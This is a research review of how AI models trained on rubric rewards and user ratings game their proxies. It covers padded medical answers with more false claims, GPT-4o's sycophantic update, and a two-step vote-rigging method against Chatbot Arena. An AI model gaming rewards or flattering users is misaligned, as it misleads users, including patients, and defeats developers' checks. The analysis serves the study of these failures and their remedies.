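These judges had some criteria, since their instructions defined the first five qualities, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a weaker preference for the original model. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, but it also rests on models' opinions.

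The rubrics' contents suggest why this happened. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the trained model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

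The answers also contained more false claims. When the model met more inclusion criteria on a given question, it tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). It seems to have made more mistakes mainly by saying more. A patient may still be worse off with three errors among 30 claims than with one among ten.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions. Among those where a majority of the judges without rubrics preferred the same model, they chose the original on 57%, and its lead in overall rating was 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The paper relates the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoidance. But that balance cannot explain these judges' ratings, because the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics and the judges never saw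 HealthBench's. A more likely reason is that the answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length on these questions, compared with 2.8 times on the others.

Each configuration had one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects could change with another.

### How easy criteria offset a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. One of its training questions comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, earns 8, and describing whiplash earns 7. An answer can therefore omit the warning signs and more than make up the lost points by meeting the other two criteria.

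The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and awards a group's weight only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. The groups and weights below come from the paper, but the two answers are invented. Answer 1 meets every criterion on recognising an emergency but covers only half of the possible causes and tests. Answer 2 covers more of the causes and tests but omits the warning signs, which are assumed here to belong to the first group.

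| Group | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | 59 | 49 |
| Possible causes | 118 | 59 | 90 |
| Examination and tests | 36 | 18 | 27 |
| Clear communication | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Score as a weighted sum** | 233 | **0.67** | **0.80** |
| **Score with whole groups only** | 233 | **0.34** | **0.09** |

Grouping also changes how much a model gains by improving on one criterion. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each one independently of the others. If it meets each of the other three half the time, a small improvement on the fourth is worth half as much as under a weighted sum, because 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. If it meets each of the other three 90% of the time, the same improvement is worth 2.9 times as much as under a weighted sum. The model then gains more by completing a nearly finished group than by meeting easy criteria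 across many groups.

ProRubric has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, such as that the answer fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The grader gives one verdict per group. Points from different groups still add up, so a strong group can compensate for a failed one.

To see what each reward pays for, the ProRubric team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured the change in reward on a scale of 100:

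| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, adding a name raises the score far more than including the key advice does. Grouping removes the gain from adding names but does not give the key advice much more weight. Even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowers the score by only about twice as much as a paraphrase raises it. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by reducing the reward for easy additions, and less by protecting the critical decision.

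The team then trained Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum for 300 steps, three times with different random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results in two ways. Coverage, the ordinary HealthBench score, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on the physicians' 34 recurring criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The criteria include whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

The answers became about four times as long. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,277 characters and met both.

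In a repeat of the training with regular checks, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. The gold scores of Gao and colleagues rose before they fell, but no checkpoint in this run showed an initial rise. Stopping early would have limited the damage only if the developer had done so very early.

### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm to faults that the rubric fails to mention, while the ProRubric team attributes it to the way scores are combined. The ProRubric experiments test both explanations, with three runs for each kind of training:

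| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
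| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. All three grouped runs did better than all three weighted-sum runs, so the method of combining scores matters in medicine.

Missing criteria matter about as much. Adding one criterion, which required the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points under the ordinary weighted sum. This test favoured the missing-criteria explanation, because the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Using ProRubric and the new criterion together gained 17.1 points, close to the sum of their separate gains (19.0), so the two changes seem to fix largely different problems.

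The good result for one overall rating fits either explanation. A judge who reads the whole list and gives a single rating no longer awards points for each item separately, but can also mark an answer down for a fault that the list omits. ProRubric's failure clauses likewise add content and change how scores combine. Removing most of them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

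Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicates and formatting did not help. This is some evidence against a simple version of the aggregation argument, in which the model misses the critical point because that point carries too little weight. The result fits better with the idea that responses often still contain the decision but obscure it with long additions.

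Length itself could still be a cause, because halving the maximum length shortened answers by 42% but still left them averaging 6,800 characters, more than twice the original model's 3,000. But ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and did better on appropriateness, so the content the model adds must matter as well as the amount.

Errors by the training grader may also have contributed. After training, a model from that grader's family passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training. When the model from the grader's family scored the answers, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28.

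Grouping alone was less useful in science, where criteria often require a derivation and give no credit for merely naming something. Training on the weighted sum reduced appropriateness there by 11.2 points on a different scale. Changing how the criteria were combined, but not their wording, recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while full ProRubric recovered 7.5. But in writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and the paper does not settle why.

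Nothing in the table restored medical appropriateness to its original level, but the team exceeded that level by fine-tuning the model on RubricHub's example answers. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, with coverage about the same as ProRubric's. Each example answer was the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection by the same kind of score did no visible harm, although the model that wrote those answers may simply have been better than Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning also reduced a larger model's accuracy on difficult science questions by 12 points.

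### Making rubrics harder to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but use only part of it to compute the reward. At each training step, they remove a random share of the criteria for each question. They score all 16 answers to the question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable.

Randomly removing criteria makes gains that depend on one criterion unreliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either 10 or 0, while the second's is between 3 and 7 about 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues' intuition is that this helps the model learn broad improvements more steadily than tricks that raise the score on one criterion,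 but they do not claim to have established the mechanism.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the grader for tests that differed from the training questions. The table gives the stronger grader's scores. Late averages cover steps 400 to 600, and the last column uses the better of two dropout rates, 30% and 50%.

| Model size and subject | Peak without dropout | Late average without dropout | Late average with dropout |
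|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in every row, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have been better each time, by about ten points or more in science. Finding the peak requires the expensive grader, so dropout is useful mainly to a developer who can't use it often enough to know when to stop. Each condition had only one run, and choosing the better dropout rate afterwards makes the method look slightly better than it is.

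In medicine, hiding criteria at a dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time. Removing similar criteria together lowers that to 50%. This improved the stronger grader's scores in both subjects and at all three sizes.

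Both graders use the rubric, so this experiment measures how much dropout limits mistaken credit, but not whether dropout helps with qualities the rubric leaves out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the grader's discretion. Its method, RLR3, trains models that answer questions about images. When a criterion has a checkable value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program checks it. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, so it cannot copy it. For the other criteria, a judge gives full, half or no credit. The judge isn't shown the image, so that it cannot work out the answer itself and credit the response for it.

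RLR3 also labels some criteria essential. An answer that fails one of them, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of zero. If the warning about bleeding were labelled essential in the warfarin rubric, an answer without it would score zero instead of tying with answer C.

Yu and colleagues compared RLR3 with training that checks only the final answer. On three sets of training data, average scores over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains are small, but they are more convincing than gains on another rubric score because many of the benchmark questions have answers that a rule can check. The comparison does not isolate the effect of essential criteria, since RLR3 also adds criteria that the simpler training lacks. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so all the averages are somewhat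 optimistic.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer without an expensive panel could watch the model's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

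The averages are per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training grader's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, and with the weak grader it never indicated that training should stop.

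Stopping at the gap's peak had a modest benefit in these runs. Across three model sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training score was highest. The benefit would probably have been larger in the science runs of Yang and colleagues, where the decline was much steeper. Using the gap also assumes that the rubric is the right target, so it cannot detect a rubric that rewards padding.

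In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions, while the model trained with the weak grader never exceeded 0.38 without the rubric. The untrained model could already satisfy most of the criteria once it knew what they were, so much of what training has to teach is which criteria a rubric is likely to include.

Comparing early answers with late ones can also reveal hacking. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the questions, answers, scores and rubrics from the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred, without telling it what the planted fault was. The best version of the agent placed the start of hacking within 20 steps of the reference point on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because self-praise in an answer looks odd only when compared with earlier answers that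 lack it.

### Disagreement among the model judges

Apart from the experts in the co-scientist study and the checkable answers in some benchmarks, these verdicts come from language models, which can disagree completely about whether training helped. The ProRubric team showed two judges answers from before and after training on the weighted sum, without the rubrics or the models' identities. This table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

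| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in three. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15, with no clear preference in the rest. The judges seem to differ on how much extra length a more complete answer justifies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the fuller answers even though it evidently detected their padding. When it checked separately for repetition and unhelpful material, at most 1% of the trained model's preferred answers passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's.

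The judges also disagree about the remedy, ProRubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one in two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The evidence that ProRubric does better than the weighted sum is stronger, because both judges gave ProRubric higher appropriateness scores.

Physicians' verdicts offer a partial check on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge that supplied the main appropriateness scores. On existing HealthBench answers, its macro F1 against individual physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and physicians scored 0.57. Training had made the answers much longer and more elaborate, so the judge may have been least reliable on the kind of answer that most needed assessing.

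## What happened to public rankings and user ratings in deployed systems

The experiments described so far used models and graders that researchers had chosen. Companies also optimise against proxies, with sales and reputations at stake, and two cases became public in unusual detail in 2025. One involved Chatbot Arena, a widely followed ranking of language models, and the other involved an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days.

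### How Chatbot Arena became a standard

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that a famous name cannot sway it. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into scores, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the Arena's rise to the fact that multiple-choice tests no longer resembled the open-ended ways people used chatbots, while Arena visitors kept bringing new questions of their own. Visitors had cast more than two million votes by October 2024, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024). The developers of several automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, cited agreement with the Arena ranking as evidence that their own rankings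 were sound, so errors in the Arena could spread to tests that looked independent of it.

A vote records which answer a visitor liked, and nobody checks whether that answer was correct. Even careful people disagree about open-ended answers. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and they rated qualities such as reasoning and organisation separately. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes below zero. Pooling thousands of visitors' votes can still produce an informative ranking.

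### Publishing the best of several scores

In spring 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version wrote shorter answers, without the experimental version's emojis and expressive tone. LMArena said that the experimental version seemed to have been optimised for human approval, and released more than 2,000 of that version's matches.

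*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared soon afterwards, written by researchers from universities, research institutes and Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. From January to March 2025, they ran a program that collected matches and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes answer that question wrongly. Companies did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could release only the best one. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not say how much any company had gained.

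Publishing the highest score brings a gain even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten such variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 15.4 points, too high. For evenly matched models, the paper derives the standard error from the number of votes:

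standard error ≈ 347 / √votes

A standard error of 10 therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant. The last three columns of this table give the expected inflation in points:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 16.9 | 24.7 |
| 1,200 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 14.3 |

A model with a true lead of 15 points would win only 52% of its matches against the runner-up, so the inflation represents a small difference in quality. It can still move a model up several places where scores are close. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

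LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap. Chance would often produce a gap of this size, but a company that always published the higher of two such scores would still gain about six points on average. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the two sides' estimates of the gain differ by only a few points. LMArena estimates about 11 points, while the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives nearly 18, partly because it uses an approximation that overstates the expected maximum.

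The paper and LMArena disagree more about variants that differ in quality. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 such variants produced a gain of about 50 points. LMArena replied that the simulation's range of quality was arbitrary. In a live test, two versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Part of the gain in such cases is real. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best of ten will on average score 34 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points come from a better model and 7 from luck. Further votes remove only the 7 points that came from luck. A rival that submits only one variant, chosen without this information, gets neither advantage.

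LMArena sees the 27 points as a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit millions of people's preferences. This defence is fair if the ranking is meant to measure what Arena visitors like, but weaker if buyers use it as a guide to correctness, since Wen and colleagues found that training can raise people's approval without making answers more accurate.

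### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Companies also get data from matches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared 29.7%. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt the model receives, and each private variant brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

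The site also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in 34% of the sampled matches, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These peaks are rough estimates, because the OpenAI figure comes from 100 matches on one day. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see what such data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix:

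| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper concludes that Arena data mainly improves a model's performance on the Arena. LMArena correctly objects that GPT-4o, not people, judged the answers in this experiment. The MMLU column is also weak evidence of overfitting, because training on conversations could improve open-ended answers of every kind without helping on a multiple-choice exam. A better comparison would have used open-ended questions from outside the Arena.

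### Rigging the votes

Besides private testing, which uses honest votes, a developer could try to add false votes, though this is harder because the site hides the models' names. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on about 1.7 million past votes, without affecting the live ranking.

The obvious attack is to recognise the favoured model's answers and vote for them. With more than 190 models on the site, however, a given model appears in only about 1% of matches. Min and colleagues therefore rigged the other matches too. All the scores come from a single fit, so a vote between two other models can change the favoured model's position. For example, a vote for a model that it has often beaten makes those earlier wins count for more. The attack has two steps:

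1. A classifier guesses from the text which models wrote the two answers. With 25 models to choose from, it was right about 79% of the time.
2. A program works out which vote would most improve the favoured model's score relative to the model one place above it, and casts that vote.

Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can raise a model's rank, but larger gains took many more. With 20,000 rigged votes, over 1% of the total, the attack raised models by about ten places, compared with about four for the obvious attack. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. The models in the main tests were also small and ranked well down the list, so the results are weaker evidence of how easily someone could push a model to first place.

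The defences were only partly effective. One filter discarded every vote against a model that had at least a 70% chance of winning. The attack still raised its target model by six or seven places, and the filter would also discard honest votes for the underdog. Another defence flagged voters whose choices differed from the usual pattern, but an attacker could mostly evade it by making about a fifth of the votes look normal.

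Min and colleagues told the operators about the risk in September 2024. The following month, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got votes past its bot checks, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Both studies show that an attack was feasible, but neither presents evidence that anyone had carried one out to promote a model.

### Rankings that depend on a few honest votes

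A ranking can also be fragile when nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of genuine votes whose removal would change first place. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ranking on the remaining votes to confirm the change.

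| Ranking | Judges | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. The most surprising results have the most influence, as in an Elo update.

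The effect is still tiny. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing a loss in a match it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by roughly an eighth of a point. Removing two such losses raises it by about a quarter of a point, while the standard error is about five points. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, so the lead of one over the other wasn't meaningful. The method searches for the worst case, whereas removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

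The basketball result suggests that rankings can be fragile even without careless voters, because a game's result does not depend on anyone's opinion. MT-Bench's ranking was less fragile, perhaps because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. It also ranked only six models, so the gaps between them could be wider. All these data are historical, and the Arena's top models in 2026 may be closer together or further apart.

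Zhao and colleagues studied careless voting by replacing 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. Random votes favour no model, so the rise and fall look like chance among closely ranked models. When they instead gave the same share of votes to each of the three models in turn, each rose four to nine places.

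Fragility and manipulation therefore need different remedies. Operators can deal with fragility by reporting close models as tied and collecting more votes. To counter manipulation, they need to identify voters and detect suspicious voting patterns, although having more honest votes also makes an attack harder.

### How the operators changed the rules

By early 2025 the site offered rankings that adjusted for the length and style of answers. These adjustments can correct only for features the operators measure, so a model that flatters visitors without writing more would keep its advantage. They also don't prevent rigging. In the simulations by Min and colleagues, the attack still moved a model up about four places on the length-adjusted ranking.

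LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private variants from academic laboratories and suggested that only some developers knew private testing was available.

The site now calls itself Arena. This table compares the paper's five recommendations with the policy that Arena published on 30 April 2026:

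| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Only the developer receives the private results, and it may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose matches to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Usually equal chances, but more matches for new and leading models |
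| List all retired models | Public list |

Arena did add other safeguards. It treats a score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the fit, an equal number of new ones will halve the inflation from selective publication, and dropping the old votes will remove it. Another rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

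These changes address lucky scores better than unequal opportunity. A company can still test many variants in private, keep the one that visitors like best and receive conversation data from the tests. The 2026 ranking is therefore a more trustworthy record of what visitors prefer, but companies can tune their models to those preferences much as before.

### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can also enter training directly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

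According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

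An invented example shows how a new reward can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on predicted user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Once the primary reward's weight falls below 60%, the flattering answer wins even with the same individual scores, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

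OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI overrode the experts' unease and released the update because the users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision. The experts had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

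The trial with users was a weak check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase, and a flattering model would probably pass. The experts used the model and judged it against OpenAI's written principles, which gave them a chance to notice a fault that raised the ratings.

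OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are still informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The episode is good evidence that a proxy based on user approval can fail in a major product, even when the company has several layers of testing and a strong incentive to avoid embarrassment. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI introduced the changes together and described its explanation as an early assessment. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train several versions of the model, each without one of the changes, and measure sycophancy in each version.

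We also can't tell from one withdrawal how often such failures happen. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the withdrawn one became notorious because users could see the change within days. A smaller shift towards agreeable answers might have raised the same ratings without anyone complaining.

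## Checks against later outcomes and known answers

Few researchers have used a proxy to choose among AI outputs and then checked how those choices turned out. The most thorough attempt concerns research ideas. A reviewer can score a proposal in an hour, but testing the idea takes weeks.

### Research ideas before and after execution

In an earlier study, natural language processing researchers rated short research proposals without knowing who wrote them, and gave higher scores to those from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to those from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the AI ideas also led to better research by paying 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI proposals and 19 of the human ones.

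Each researcher named preferred topics from a list of seven and received a random proposal on one of them, with no sign of its source. The rules allowed changes to experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but no substantial change to the proposed method. The researchers had three months, worked about 100 hours each on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews on a form much like the first one. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

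| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Change | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.049 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.010 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.760 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.078 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.879 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.052 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.976 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.628 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but that reversal could be chance. The human lead is significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but this ignores that reviews of the same project tend to agree. When each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

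Reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores were too generous. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting the paper would then be. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which the reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

### Other explanations for the fall

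Poor execution of the AI ideas seems an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality (3.58 out of 5) and almost the same score for faithfulness to the proposal (6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones). The researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, compared with 113 for the human ones), which may have hurt those projects, although the people working on them knew their topics slightly better.

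Changes made during execution explain only a little of the larger drop in scores for AI ideas. AI proposals often included large evaluations by experts or native speakers that could not be completed in the time available. In six projects, all with AI ideas, the researchers replaced these with automatic evaluation. For one of the six, a reviewer of the proposal had singled out the native-speaker evaluation as a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was missing. When Si and colleagues excluded all six projects, scores for AI ideas still fell significantly further than scores for human ideas.

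Dropout is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One had received an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them really left because their projects were going badly, the finished projects would look better than a random sample of ideas, and this bias could differ between the two groups.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether an idea is new. Reviewers may recognise earlier work more easily in a full paper, or they may mark everything down after reading disappointing results. The second explanation fits the study's finding that overall scores after execution correlated highly with the scores on all the separate measures. The novelty scores may therefore be a poor measure of novelty, at least in the second round.

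The ban on changing the method may also have lowered the final scores. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traced how eight published ideas developed and found that, in each, a particular result or paper led the researchers to revise one part of the idea. Someone who owned one of the 43 projects could have made such a revision after the first disappointing result. Those projects' scores measure how good the ideas were as written, and an idea that scored poorly may work after one revision.

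For a selector, the most important rival explanation is how the AI ideas were chosen for the first study. The AI system generated thousands of ideas, and a tournament judged by a model picked the ones that reviewers saw, while the human experts simply submitted their own. Tournament winners tend to be worse than their ratings suggest, but this alone can't explain the fall. The "before" scores came from people who judged the winners afresh, so those scores didn't include any luck from the tournament.

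Any taste that the model judge and the human reviewers share would still affect the reviewers' scores. Suppose a proposal's score on paper is the sum of its quality and its surface appeal, which are independent and vary equally. Half of the tournament winners' lead would then come from appeal, and execution would remove that half. Human ideas not selected this way would have no such lead to lose. Separating this effect from a general weakness in AI ideas would require executing a random sample of the ideas that the tournament rejected.

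### Whether the first scores could pick the better ideas

Someone choosing among AI ideas needs to know whether the ones with higher scores before execution also did better afterwards. These are the correlations between the two rounds:

| Measure | 24 AI ideas | 19 human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

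None of these correlations is clearly different from zero. With a sample of 24, a correlation must be about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant, and even the one for excitement is only −0.32. The study therefore gives no reason to think that funding the AI ideas reviewers found most exciting would have worked better than choosing among them at random.

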